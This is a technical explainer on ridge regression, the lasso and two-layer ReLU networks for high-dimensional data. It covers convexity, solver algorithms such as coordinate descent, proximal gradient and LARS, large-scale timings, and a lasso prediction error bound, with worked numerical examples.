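# Ridge, Lasso and Deep Learning in High Dimensions: When Convexity Makes Estimation Tractable

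## What are ridge, lasso and neural network estimators?

Ridge regression, the lasso and neural networks are methods for estimating how an outcome depends on measured variables called predictors. Each method chooses its coefficients by minimising a training objective, which is the error on the training data plus, usually, a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge and lasso fit a linear formula, and their objectives are convex, which lets a computer find the minimum and prove that it is the minimum. Neural networks fit much richer functions, but their objectives are not convex. The difference matters most for high-dimensional data, where the number of predictors is comparable to or larger than the number of observations. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) gives two examples: genetic variants, which can number in the millions, and document classification, with tens of thousands of predictors.

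### Least squares with more predictors than observations

Suppose there are n observations, each with an outcome y and p predictors. The linear model treats every outcome as a weighted sum of its predictors plus noise:

y = Xb + noise

Here y is the list of n outcomes, X is the table of predictors with n rows and p columns, and b is the vector of p unknown coefficients. (Subtracting the mean from every column removes the need for an intercept.) Least squares, the classical method, chooses the b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared differences between the outcomes and the fitted values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the equations

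XᵀX b = Xᵀy

These have a single solution only if no column of X is a linear combination of the others. When p exceeds n, this condition fails, because more than n columns of length n cannot be linearly independent. Some nonzero vector v then satisfies Xv = 0, and adding v to any solution leaves every fitted value unchanged. Hastie notes that there are infinitely many solutions in this case, and that all of them fit the data exactly if the rows of X are linearly independent.

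Suppose a dataset has one observation, with outcome 2 and two predictors both equal to 1. The coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (100, −98) all fit it perfectly. For a new case whose predictors are 1 and 0, they predict 2, 0, 1 and 100. The data don't favour any of these predictions over the others, so choosing one requires a further assumption, such as sparsity. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) describes an experiment that measures the expression of 30,000 genes, of which a biologist might expect at most a couple of hundred to change.

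Least-squares coefficients can become inaccurate well before p reaches n. If two predictors are nearly identical, XᵀX has an eigenvalue close to zero. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) showed in *Ridge Regression* that the expected squared distance between the least-squares coefficients and the true ones equals the noise variance times the sum of 1/eigenvalue over all p eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.01 therefore contributes a hundred times the noise variance.

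### Ridge and lasso

Ridge regression adds a penalty on squared coefficients. It minimises

½‖y − Xb‖² + (λ/2)(b₁² + … + bₚ²)

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a formula, b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with I the identity matrix. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX by λ, so none is zero and the inverse always exists. In the tiny case above, ridge with λ = 1 gives (2/3, 2/3), and as λ shrinks towards zero the answer approaches (1, 1), which is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares.

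Hoerl had suggested the estimator in 1962. Hoerl and Kennard were thinking of engineers and chemists with correlated predictors. They assumed that X had rank p, which rules out p > n, but the same formula also works when p > n.

The lasso (the name abbreviates "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") replaces squares with absolute values. It minimises

½‖y − Xb‖² + λ(|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the lasso to statistics in an equivalent form that caps the sum of absolute coefficients at a chosen bound. He wanted to combine the strengths of subset selection and ridge. Subset selection keeps only some predictors, so its models are easy to interpret, but a small change in the data can produce a very different subset. Ridge is stable but keeps every predictor. In his example, which used data from men awaiting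 prostate surgery, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measures as predictors of prostate-specific antigen, the same three that subset selection chose.

Geophysicists had used similar methods earlier. Candès and colleagues trace the use of absolute values to reflection seismology, where the aim was a sparse record of the boundaries between underground layers, and they credit the first proposal to Claerbout and Muir. In *Robust Modeling with Erratic Data* (1973), Claerbout and Muir mainly wanted to protect estimates from blunders, so they put the absolute values on the data errors. Their example is an experiment that yields 2.17, 2.14 and then 1638.03. The mean, which minimises squared error, is 547.45, while the median, which minimises absolute error, is 2.17. The lasso puts absolute values on the coefficients, and the survey *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) credits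 its first formulation to a 1986 geophysics paper by Santosa and Symes.

The two penalties are easiest to compare when the predictors are orthonormal, meaning that XᵀX = I (which requires p ≤ n). The squared error then splits into p separate pieces, one for each coefficient. Write c for the least-squares value of a coefficient. Ridge minimises ½(b − c)² + (λ/2)b², and setting the derivative b − c + λb to zero gives

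ridge: b = c / (1 + λ)

Lasso minimises ½(b − c)² + λ|b|. For positive b the derivative is b − c + λ, which vanishes at b = c − λ, and this is a legitimate answer only if c is larger than λ. If c lies between −λ and λ, the objective rises on both sides of zero, so zero is the minimiser. For negative c the picture is mirrored. Altogether,

lasso: b = sign(c) · max(|c| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. With λ = 1 the two rules give:

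| Least-squares coefficient | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −3 | −1.5 | −2 |

Ridge halves every coefficient, so it shrinks the largest ones the most and never reduces any to exactly zero. Lasso moves each coefficient toward zero by 1, stopping if it reaches zero. They differ because the squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so removing the last bit of a coefficient barely lowers it, whereas the absolute-value penalty keeps the slope λ all the way down.

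The ridge divisor and the lasso threshold depend on where an author puts the factor ½ in the objective. In *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, Ryan Tibshirani leaves it out of the ridge penalty and so divides by 1 + 2λ. Hastie leaves it out of the squared error in the lasso, which halves the threshold. Values of λ from different papers can be compared directly only if the objectives are scaled the same way.

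With correlated predictors the lasso has no such simple formula, but it can still set coefficients exactly to zero, which Robert Tibshirani explained geometrically. For two coefficients, the points that satisfy the lasso's bound form a square with its corners on the axes. The curves of equal squared error are ellipses around the least-squares solution, and the lasso solution is where the growing ellipse first touches the square. That is often a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The corresponding region for ridge is a disc, which has no corners. With three or more correlated predictors, the lasso may not simply shrink each least-squares coefficient towards zero, and a coefficient can even change sign.

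The penalties also reflect different assumptions about the coefficients. Hastie points out that the ridge estimate is the Bayesian posterior mean when the coefficients have a normal prior centered at zero. The matching prior for the lasso is a Laplace distribution, which has more weight close to zero and longer tails. Ridge therefore suits problems with many modest effects, while the lasso suits those with a few larger ones.

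### Two-layer ReLU networks

A neural network first builds new predictors out of the old ones and then combines them linearly. In a two-layer ReLU network, each of m hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. (ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit".) The prediction for an observation with predictors x is

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁ᵀx) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘᵀx)

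where each wₖ is a vector of p first-layer weights and each aₖ is a single second-layer weight. A constant input of 1 lets each unit shift the point at which it switches on. Deep networks stack more layers of the same kind. The weights add up quickly: 1,000 predictors and 100 hidden units make 100,100 weights, where ridge or lasso would have 1,000 coefficients.

The training objective resembles the one for ridge:

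½ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (λ/2)(sum of all squared weights)

Practitioners call the second term weight decay, and some set λ to zero. If we fixed the first-layer weights in advance and fitted only a₁ to aₘ, the outputs of the m hidden units would be fixed features, and training would be ridge regression on them. The network differs from ridge here only because it also fits the w's.

No general formula gives the best weights, so practitioners search for them, most simply by gradient descent. The method starts from random weights and computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the objective with respect to each weight. It then moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats:

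new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

In practice most people estimate the gradient from a small random batch of observations at each step, which takes less computation. Either way the search uses only local information, and with the full gradient it stops wherever the gradient is zero.

### Convexity, minima and saddle points

Whether a point of zero gradient is the right place to stop depends on the shape of the objective. A function L is convex if, for any two points u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

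L(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ tL(u) + (1 − t)L(v)

The graph of a convex function between two points never rises above the straight line that joins them. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby, and a global minimum is a lowest point overall. For a convex function, every local minimum is a global minimum. Suppose u were a local minimum and some other point v were lower. The line from u to v slopes downwards and the graph lies on or below it, so there are points right next to u that are lower than u, which is a contradiction. If the function is also smooth, any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum.

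Squared error is convex in b, and so are the sum of squares and the sum of absolute values of its entries. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the ridge and lasso objectives are convex for any data, even when p > n. Claerbout and Muir also observed that sums of absolute errors are convex, and that they have more than one minimiser only where the bottom is flat.

That exception matters for the lasso. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, explain that the ridge objective is strictly convex (the inequality above is strict between distinct points), which guarantees a single solution, but the lasso objective may not be. In the small case with two identical predictors and outcome 2, any non-negative coefficients that sum to 1 are optimal for the lasso with λ = 1, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Under mild conditions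 on X, the lasso solution is also unique. When it isn't, all the solutions give the same minimum value.

Network objectives are not convex, and two weights suffice to show it. Drop the ReLU for a moment and let the prediction be a·w·x, with a single observation x = 1, y = 1 and no penalty. The objective is

L(a, w) = ½(1 − aw)²

At (1, 1) and (−1, −1) the fit is perfect and L is 0. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), L is ½, which is above the line joining the two values of L, so L is not convex. Light weight decay does not make it convex, because the objective becomes λ at the two ends and stays ½ at the origin.

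The origin is also a saddle point, a point with zero gradient from which some directions lead down and others up. Moving away from it lowers L along the line a = w and raises L along a = −w. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5375, 0.5375) and continues to a perfect fit. From (0.5, −0.5) it goes to (0.4375, −0.4375) and continues towards the saddle. Only starting points exactly on the line a = −w lead to the saddle, because even a tiny difference between a and −w grows until gradient descent moves away from it.

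This objective has no spurious local minimum, meaning a point lower than all its neighbours but higher than the global minimum. Its gradient is zero only at the saddle and at the perfect fits, where aw = 1. Nonconvexity can therefore be harmless, but without convexity there is no general guarantee that every local minimum is global. Putting the ReLU back makes matters somewhat worse. The prediction becomes a·max(0, w), which is still the product aw for positive w. The objective is still nonconvex, since (2, ½) and (½, 2) fit perfectly but their midpoint does not. When w is negative, the unit outputs zero and small changes to either weight have no effect, so gradient descent started there never moves.

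### Computing, estimating and representing

How useful each of these estimators is depends on whether a computer can find the minimum of the training objective, whether the minimiser predicts new data well, and whether the model can represent the target. If one of these is true, we still know little about whether the others are.

Least squares with p > n is easy to compute, and the minimum is a perfect fit, but in the case above, perfect fits gave predictions for a new observation that differed by as much as 100. Ridge with an enormous λ has a unique minimum that is also easy to compute, but the resulting coefficients are all practically zero. The measure for the second question is prediction error, the expected error on new data, which Mehta and colleagues distinguish from the accuracy of the coefficients. If two predictors always move together, no amount of data can separate their effects,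 but predictions may still be excellent as long as the pair keeps moving together.

Best subset selection penalises the number of nonzero coefficients, which is not convex. Ryan Tibshirani notes that in theory its error is close to the best that any method could guarantee, with no conditions on X, but that computing it exactly is infeasible for even moderately large problems. He also doubts that people should always prefer it to the lasso even if they could compute it, because its lack of shrinkage may make it less accurate when the data are noisy.

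The functions a model can represent depend only on the model. If the target is y = |x|, with x spread evenly on both sides of zero, the best straight line is flat, and neither more data nor a better algorithm will improve it. A ReLU network with two hidden units can represent the target exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but training may not find those weights. Suppose both first-layer weights are positive and the network already fits the data perfectly for positive x. Both units then output zero for every negative x, the gradient is zero, and no small change to the weights improves the fit, so gradient descent stops without fitting the data for negative x.

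## Why can ridge and lasso be computed efficiently?

The ridge and lasso objectives are convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is a global minimum. Convexity alone does not make the solver fast, and some convex problems are intractable. Ridge and lasso are fast to compute because their algorithms need little more than products of the table X with a vector. With n = 200 observations and p = 20,000 predictors, each product takes np = 4 million multiplications, or a few milliseconds on a laptop.

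### Convexity and uniqueness

The convexity of both objectives follows from two short facts. The first is an identity that holds for any vectors r and q and any t between 0 and 1, and that anyone can check by expanding the squares:

‖tr + (1 − t)q‖² = t‖r‖² + (1 − t)‖q‖² − t(1 − t)‖r − q‖²

Dropping the last term can only increase the right-hand side, so the squared length of a mixture is at most the same mixture of the squared lengths. Setting r = y − Xu and q = y − Xv proves that the squared error is convex in b, and setting r = u and q = v proves the same for the ridge penalty. The lasso penalty is convex by the second fact, the triangle inequality |tu + (1 − t)v| ≤ t|u| + (1 − t)|v|, applied to each coefficient.

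The same identity shows that ridge has only one solution. Suppose two different vectors u and v both attained the minimum. At their midpoint the squared error is no higher than its average over u and v, and the penalty is lower than its average by (λ/8)‖u − v‖². The midpoint would therefore have a lower objective than the minimum, which is a contradiction. (A minimum exists because the objective is continuous and grows without limit as b moves away from zero.)

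For the lasso, this argument shows only that all solutions have the same fitted values. The sum of absolute values is not strictly convex, so the midpoint of two solutions u and v is guaranteed to improve on them only through the squared error, by ⅛‖X(u − v)‖². Since nothing can improve on a solution, this term must be zero, which means Xu = Xv. When p > n, there are always different vectors that satisfy this equation, so the lasso can have several solutions. They all have the same sum of absolute coefficients, but their predictions for new observations may differ.

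### Two formulas for ridge

At the ridge solution the gradient of the objective is zero:

Xᵀ(Xb − y) + λb = 0

Collecting the terms in b gives (XᵀX + λI)b = Xᵀy. This is a system of p equations in p unknowns, and its solution is the ridge formula given earlier.

The gradient equation also leads to a smaller system. It can be rearranged as b = Xᵀa, where a = (y − Xb)/λ is a vector of length n. So the p coefficients depend on only n numbers, one per observation. Replacing b by Xᵀa in the definition of a gives λa = y − XXᵀa, or

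(XXᵀ + λI)a = y, and then b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

The matrix to invert is now n by n. The earlier example had one observation with outcome 2, two predictors equal to 1, and λ = 1. In that case XXᵀ = 2, so the system is the single equation 3a = 2. This gives a = 2/3 and b = (2/3, 2/3), the same answer as before, which took two equations.

This saves a lot of computation when p is much larger than n. Solving a dense system of p equations takes roughly p³ operations, which is 8×10¹² for p = 20,000. With n = 200, forming XXᵀ takes about n²p = 8×10⁸ operations, and solving the n-by-n system adds only n³ = 8×10⁶. On a machine that does 10¹⁰ operations a second, solving the p-by-p system takes about 13 minutes, while forming XXᵀ and solving the smaller system takes about a tenth of a second. Memory use also falls by a factor of 10,000, from 3.2 gigabytes for XᵀX to 320 kilobytes for XXᵀ in double precision.

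The small system also makes it quick to try many values of λ. The eigendecomposition XXᵀ = UDUᵀ takes on the order of n³ operations but is computed only once. Since a = U(D + λI)⁻¹Uᵀy, each additional value of λ then takes about n² operations for a and np for b.

Kernel ridge regression, which fits nonlinear functions, solves a system of the same form with XXᵀ replaced by another n-by-n table of similarities between observations. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Enabled Large-Scale Optimization Using Randomized Linear Algebra*, say that solving the system directly is limited to about n = 10,000, because running time grows as n³ and storage as n².

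When n and p are both large, practitioners use iterative methods such as conjugate gradient, which improves b along a sequence of search directions and needs one product with XᵀX + λI per step. For the XᵀX part of this product, Deng and Mazumder (2026), in *ParaDeAl*, recommend computing Xᵀ(Xb) when p is much larger than n, and forming XᵀX once and reusing it when n is much larger than p. For n = 200 and p = 20,000, computing Xᵀ(Xb) takes 8 million multiplications, while multiplying b by a precomputed XᵀX takes 400 million.

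### Coordinate descent

The lasso has no closed form for general X, but with all coefficients except one held fixed, it becomes the one-predictor problem that soft thresholding solves. Coordinate descent exploits this. For predictor j, with column xⱼ:

1. Compute z = xⱼᵀ(y − Xb) + ‖xⱼ‖²bⱼ, which measures how well xⱼ matches the part of y that the other predictors leave unexplained.
2. Set bⱼ = sign(z)·max(|z| − λ, 0)/‖xⱼ‖².
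3. Update the residual y − Xb and go on to the next predictor.

Each coefficient costs about 2n multiplications, so a full cycle over all p predictors costs about 2np.

Suppose two predictors have length 1, with x₁ᵀx₂ = 0.5, x₁ᵀy = 3, x₂ᵀy = 2.5 and λ = 1. Starting from zero, coordinate descent for the lasso first gives b₁ = 3 − 1 = 2, then b₂ = (2.5 − 0.5×2) − 1 = 0.5. The next two cycles give (1.75, 0.625) and (1.6875, 0.65625), and the estimates converge to (5/3, 2/3). Each cycle after the first divides the remaining error by 4.

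It is not obvious that this should reach the minimum. With a penalty such as |b₁ − b₂|, coordinate descent can stop too early, at a point where the objective falls only if both coefficients move together. The lasso avoids this problem because its penalty is a sum of separate terms, one per coefficient. If no change to a single coefficient lowers the objective, then every predictor satisfies

- xⱼᵀ(y − Xb) = λ·sign(bⱼ) if bⱼ is not zero,
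- |xⱼᵀ(y − Xb)| ≤ λ if bⱼ is zero.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and because the problem is convex, they hold only at a global minimum. They also imply that the lasso selects variables only when λ is below the largest |xⱼᵀy|; otherwise, all coefficients are zero.

Software usually solves for a whole sequence of penalties, starting from that largest useful λ and working down. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Cyclic Coordinate Descent Methods for Elastic Net Penalized Linear Models*, describe the standard ways to reduce this work. A warm start begins each fit at the solution for the previous λ. An active set restricts the cycles to predictors that currently matter, so that a cycle over 50 of them with n = 200 takes about 20,000 multiplications instead of 8 million. A screening rule selects predictors to leave out at first. When moving from λ₁ to a smaller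 λ₂, the "strong rule" drops predictor j if |xⱼᵀ(y − Xb)| at the old solution is below 2λ₂ − λ₁. If λ goes from 10 to 9, for instance, the rule drops every predictor for which this value is below 8. The rule can drop a predictor by mistake, so the solver checks the KKT conditions for all p predictors afterwards and puts back any that fail.

Coordinate descent is now the most common way to fit linear models with a lasso penalty, according to *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets* (2026), which credits the glmnet package with popularizing it. It is the natural first choice on an ordinary processor, especially when few coefficients are nonzero.

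### Proximal gradient

Coordinate descent updates one coefficient after another, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) badly. Proximal gradient changes all p coefficients at once. Let M be the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the squared error and then soft-thresholds the result:

1. u = b + (1/M)Xᵀ(y − Xb)
2. bⱼ = sign(uⱼ)·max(|uⱼ| − λ/M, 0) for every j

These steps work because M bounds the curvature of the squared error. The squared error is therefore never greater than a quadratic that has curvature M in every direction and matches its value and slope at the current b. Adding the lasso penalty to this quadratic gives an upper bound on the lasso objective. The bound splits into p separate problems, one for each coefficient, and the two steps above minimise it exactly. Since the bound equals the objective at the current b, the objective never rises from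 one iteration to the next.

Each iteration requires one product with X and one with Xᵀ, about 2np multiplications, the same as a cycle of coordinate descent. In the two-predictor example, M is 1.5 and the first iterations give (1.33, 1.00), (1.44, 0.89) and (1.52, 0.81). The error shrinks by a third each time, so reducing it a millionfold takes about 34 iterations. Coordinate descent, which fits its step to each predictor and uses every update immediately, takes about 10 cycles.

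For any X and y, the objective after k iterations exceeds the minimum by at most

M‖b₀ − b*‖² / (2k)

where b₀ is the starting point and b* a solution. Accelerated proximal gradient, often called FISTA, improves on this using an idea that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. It applies the same two steps to a point slightly beyond the current one, at b + ((k − 1)/(k + 2))(b − previous b), and the bound becomes

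2M‖b₀ − b*‖² / (k + 1)²

If M‖b₀ − b*‖² equals 1, the first bound guarantees an error of at most one millionth after 500,000 iterations, and the second after about 1,400. The extra computation per iteration is negligible. Both iteration counts are for the worst case, and convergence is often much faster, as in the example.

Proximal gradient works well on GPUs and on problems where X is available only through a routine that multiplies by it. Many fits can also share one matrix product. Deng and Mazumder ran 3,125 combinations of penalties, step sizes and starting points together on data with n = 500 and p = 1,000. One GPU took 0.49 seconds, while 16 CPU threads running the combinations one at a time took 207 seconds. Their problem also caps the number of nonzero coefficients, which makes it nonconvex, but most of the running time goes to the same matrix products as in the lasso.

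### The path algorithm LARS

Both methods above approximate the solution at one λ at a time. LARS (least-angle regression), which Efron, Hastie, Johnstone and Robert Tibshirani published in 2004, can compute the exact lasso solution for every λ in a single run. It works because the KKT conditions for the nonzero coefficients are linear equations in b and λ, so the solution moves in a straight line as λ changes, as long as the same coefficients stay nonzero with the same signs.

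1. Start at the largest |xⱼᵀy|, where every coefficient is zero, and make the predictor that attains it active.
2. Lower λ, moving the active coefficients so that |xⱼᵀ(y − Xb)| = λ for each active predictor.
3. Stop when an inactive predictor reaches |xⱼᵀ(y − Xb)| = λ, and make it active, or when an active coefficient reaches zero, and remove it.
4. Compute the new direction and continue.

In the two-predictor example, the path begins at λ = 3. As λ decreases from 3 to 2, only the first predictor is active, with b₁ = 3 − λ and x₂ᵀ(y − Xb) = 1 + λ/2. The latter equals λ at λ = 2, where the second predictor becomes active. For λ between 2 and 0, the solution is b₁ = (7 − 2λ)/3 and b₂ = (4 − 2λ)/3. This gives (5/3, 2/3) at λ = 1, which is the limit of coordinate descent, and the least-squares coefficients (7/3, 4/3) at λ = 0.

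Each LARS step takes about np operations to find the next event, plus a smaller number to update the equations for the active predictors. With n = 200 and p = 20,000, a path of 200 steps takes about 8×10⁸ operations, the same as the n-by-n method for ridge. Paths usually have about that many steps, but on some contrived datasets the number of straight pieces grows exponentially with p. LARS is most useful for small and medium problems that require the exact path. When thousands of predictors become active, coordinate descent on a grid of λ values is normally faster.

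### The duality gap

An iterative solver needs a stopping rule. Small changes between iterations are weak evidence of convergence, because a slow solver also makes small changes when it is far from the minimum. A better test for the lasso is to compare the current objective value with a lower bound on the minimum, which takes one extra product with Xᵀ to compute.

Take any vector θ of length n that satisfies |xⱼᵀθ| ≤ λ for every predictor. For any b, write r = y − Xb. Since ½‖r − θ‖² is never negative, ½‖r‖² ≥ rᵀθ − ½‖θ‖². Adding the penalty to both sides gives

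½‖r‖² + λ Σ|bⱼ| ≥ yᵀθ − ½‖θ‖² + Σ(λ|bⱼ| − bⱼxⱼᵀθ)

Every term in the last sum is at least zero, by the condition on θ. So the lasso objective is at least

D(θ) = yᵀθ − ½‖θ‖²

whatever b is. Maximising D over the allowed θ is the dual problem, and the duality gap is the objective at the candidate b minus D(θ). The minimum lies between those two numbers, so the candidate is above the minimum by at most the gap. A usual choice of θ is the current residual, scaled down if necessary until it satisfies the condition.

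Suppose there is one observation with y = 3, one predictor equal to 1, and λ = 1. For the candidate b = 1.5, the objective is ½(1.5)² + 1.5 = 2.625. The residual is 1.5, which is too large because |θ| may not exceed 1, so scale it down to θ = 1. Then D = 3 − ½ = 2.5. The gap is 0.125, and the candidate is at most 0.125 above the optimum without anyone having found the optimum. (It is b = 2, with an objective of exactly 2.5.)

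The gap can overstate how far the objective is above its minimum. For b = 2.5 the objective is again 2.625, but the residual 0.5 already satisfies the condition and gives D = 1.375, a gap of 1.25. Scaling θ up to 1, which the condition also permits, restores the bound of 2.5. As b approaches a solution, the residual approaches the best θ and the gap goes to zero. This convergence to zero depends on convexity. Nonconvex problems also have lower bounds, but these are not generally guaranteed to reach the minimum.

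For ridge, strict convexity gives an even simpler certificate of near-optimality. If g is the gradient at a candidate solution, the objective there exceeds its minimum by at most ‖g‖²/(2λ).

A small gap guarantees that the objective is nearly optimal, but the coefficients can still be far from the solution. For ridge, a gap of G guarantees that the squared distance from b to the solution is at most 2G/λ, so with λ = 0.001, a gap of 0.001 still allows a distance of up to about 1.4. For the lasso with p > n, there may be more than one solution.

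The gap can also speed up the solver. If the gap is G, the best θ lies within √(2G) of the current one. Any predictor with |xⱼᵀθ| + ‖xⱼ‖√(2G) < λ must have a coefficient of zero in every solution, so the solver can delete it permanently. With λ = 1, predictors of length 1 and a gap of 0.005, this removes every predictor with |xⱼᵀθ| below 0.9. Unlike the strong rule, this "gap safe" rule never needs correcting. The Python library scikit-learn greatly reduced its lasso fitting times in version 1.8, mainly by adding gap safe rules to coordinate descent.

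### Timings on large problems

Current solvers can fit a lasso with tens of millions of observations or predictors. *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (2026) presents PDHCG-CQP, a solver that alternates steps on the original variables with steps on the dual variables. Its tests include nine lasso problems on sparse data, where at most 2 entries of X in 1,000 are nonzero. With the objective scaled as above, λ was 0.5% of the value at which all coefficients become zero. These are five of the times, in seconds on Nvidia H100 GPUs:

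| Dataset | n | p | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rcv1_test | 677,399 | 47,236 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| kdda2010_test | 510,302 | 20,216,830 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| avazu-app | 40,428,967 | 1,000,000 | 218 | 46 |
| kdda2010_train | 8,407,752 | 20,216,830 | 341 | 125 |
| avazu-site | 25,832,830 | 1,000,000 | 1,643 | 504 |

Size explains only part of the differences in running time. The avazu-site problem took more than seven times as long as avazu-app on one GPU, even though it has fewer observations, the same number of predictors and the same density. Worse conditioning is a likely cause. The choice of algorithm matters at least as much. COPT, a commercial solver that uses an interior-point method, solved only two of the nine problems within two hours. Interior-point methods reach high accuracy in few iterations, but they factorise large matrices, and Rathore and colleagues note that the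 computation this requires grows with the cube of the problem size.

Wang and colleagues compared glmnet with their own version of coordinate descent, which updates small blocks of coefficients together. Each run used a single processor thread and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, at 100 values of λ. With n = 100 and p = 1,000,000, glmnet took 6.3 seconds and the block version took 3.3. With n = 500 and p = 10,000,000, they took 389 and 346 seconds, and with n = p = 50,000, they took 4,956 and 1,467 seconds. The ordinary lasso would probably take less time, because squared error needs less work per cycle than logistic regression.

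No solver is best on every problem. Rathore and colleagues tested a combination of the ridge and lasso penalties with every coefficient restricted to between 0 and 1. On dense data with n = 463,715 and p = 4,367, their GPU solver NysADMM finished in 811 seconds and none of its competitors succeeded. On sparse data with n = 16,087 and p = 150,360, the competing solver SCS finished in 53 seconds, while NysADMM reached the one-hour time limit without finishing.

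### Conditioning, memory and the choice of λ

Convexity guarantees that the solver is approaching a global minimum, but convergence can still be slow. In the two-predictor example, each cycle of coordinate descent multiplies the error by (x₁ᵀx₂)². When x₁ᵀx₂ is 0.5, reducing the error a millionfold takes about 10 cycles. When it is 0.99 and both coefficients remain nonzero, the same reduction takes almost 700.

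The usual measure of this difficulty is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX + λI divided by the smallest. When p > n, the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is zero, so the condition number is 1 + L/λ, where L is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Weak penalties therefore make ridge harder to compute iteratively. The number of conjugate gradient steps grows, at worst, with the square root of the condition number.

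Rathore and colleagues compared plain conjugate gradient with a preconditioned version on artificial ridge problems with n = p = 65,536. The preconditioned version multiplies the matrix by random vectors to estimate its largest eigenvalues, then rescales the problem to lower the condition number. When the condition number was about 73, the plain method was somewhat faster. When it was about one million, the preconditioned method was 7.2 times as fast as the plain one. The researchers chose the eigenvalues in these problems, and real data may fall anywhere between the two cases.

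Memory is often the first limit. In the same experiments, X alone fills 34 gigabytes, and the direct method, a QR factorisation, ran out of memory. Sparse storage postpones the problem. The kdda2010_train data have about 300 million nonzero entries, which fit on one GPU, but storing the full table, zeros included, would take 1.4 petabytes. Any step that replaces the zeros with other values, such as explicitly subtracting each column's mean, would make the data too large to store.

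Convexity also doesn't determine λ, which most people choose by cross-validation. They split the observations into, say, ten groups, fit on nine, measure the error on the tenth, repeat until each group has been left out once, and pick the λ with the lowest average error. With 100 candidate values this takes 1,000 fits, although warm starts make most of them fast. Ridge has a shortcut for leaving out one observation at a time. For a fixed λ and X, the prediction error for observation i when the fit excludes it is exactly aᵢ divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹. After one eigendecomposition of XXᵀ, computing all n errors takes about n² operations for each candidate λ.

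Even though each fit is a convex problem, the error on held-out data may not be a convex function of λ and can have several local minima. A grid search works well enough when there is only one λ to choose. Rathore and colleagues instead differentiated the held-out error through the lasso solver and adjusted λ by gradient descent. The error fell steadily in their demonstration, but the method is not guaranteed to find the best λ. It is more attractive when there are many penalties to tune, because the size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of penalties.

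## When do ridge and lasso estimate well?

The lasso predicts well when few coefficients are nonzero and those are large compared with the noise. Ridge does not need sparsity, but when p is much larger than n it works well only if most of the signal lies along a few directions in which the predictors vary a lot. When the signal is so weak that no single coefficient stands out, ridge can still improve prediction a little, while the lasso usually does not improve it at all.

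From here on, b is the vector of true coefficients in y = Xb + e, where the noise e has variance σ², and b̂ is an estimate of b. No method can remove σ² from the prediction error. The rest of the error is the excess risk.

### The lasso error bound

Suppose every predictor is scaled so that its column has length √n, and the noise is normal and independent across observations. Let d = b̂ − b be the error in the lasso coefficients, and let ‖d‖₁ be the sum of its absolute values. Let d_S be the errors on the s coefficients that are truly nonzero, and d_N the errors on the other p − s. The argument below uses the conditions introduced in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov, 2008).

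1. Compare the estimate with the truth. Since b̂ minimises the lasso objective, its objective is no higher than that of b. Substituting y = Xb + e and cancelling ½‖e‖² gives ½‖Xd‖² ≤ eᵀXd + λ(‖b‖₁ − ‖b̂‖₁).
2. Make λ large enough to dominate the noise. The term eᵀXd is at most ‖d‖₁ times the largest |xⱼᵀe|. If λ is at least twice that largest value, then eᵀXd ≤ (λ/2)‖d‖₁. Each xⱼᵀe has standard deviation σ√n, so λ = 4σ√(n log p) is large enough with probability at least 1 − 2/p.
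3. Derive the cone condition. Where the true coefficient is zero, all of b̂ is error, so ‖b‖₁ − ‖b̂‖₁ ≤ ‖d_S‖₁ − ‖d_N‖₁. Steps 1 and 2 then give ½‖Xd‖² ≤ (3λ/2)‖d_S‖₁ − (λ/2)‖d_N‖₁. The left side is never negative, so ‖d_N‖₁ ≤ 3‖d_S‖₁.
4. Apply the restricted eigenvalue condition. It requires a number κ > 0 such that ‖Xd‖ ≥ κ√n‖d_S‖ for every d that satisfies the cone condition. Since ‖d_S‖₁ ≤ √s‖d_S‖, step 3 gives ‖Xd‖² ≤ 3λ√s‖d_S‖ ≤ 3λ√s‖Xd‖/(κ√n).

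Dividing by ‖Xd‖ and squaring gives the bound:

‖Xd‖²/n ≤ 9λ²s/(κ²n²) = 144σ² s log p / (κ²n)

The left side is the average squared error of the fitted values. The constant 144 comes from loose inequalities, and with n = 1,000, p = 10,000, s = 10 and κ = 1 the bound is about 13σ², which is useless as a guarantee. The rate s log p / n is more informative. If we knew the ten relevant predictors in advance, least squares on those ten would have an average error of σ²s/n, or 0.01σ². The rate for the lasso is higher by a factor of log p, which is 9.2 here. This factor is small for a search among 10,000 predictors, and squaring p to 100 million would only double it.

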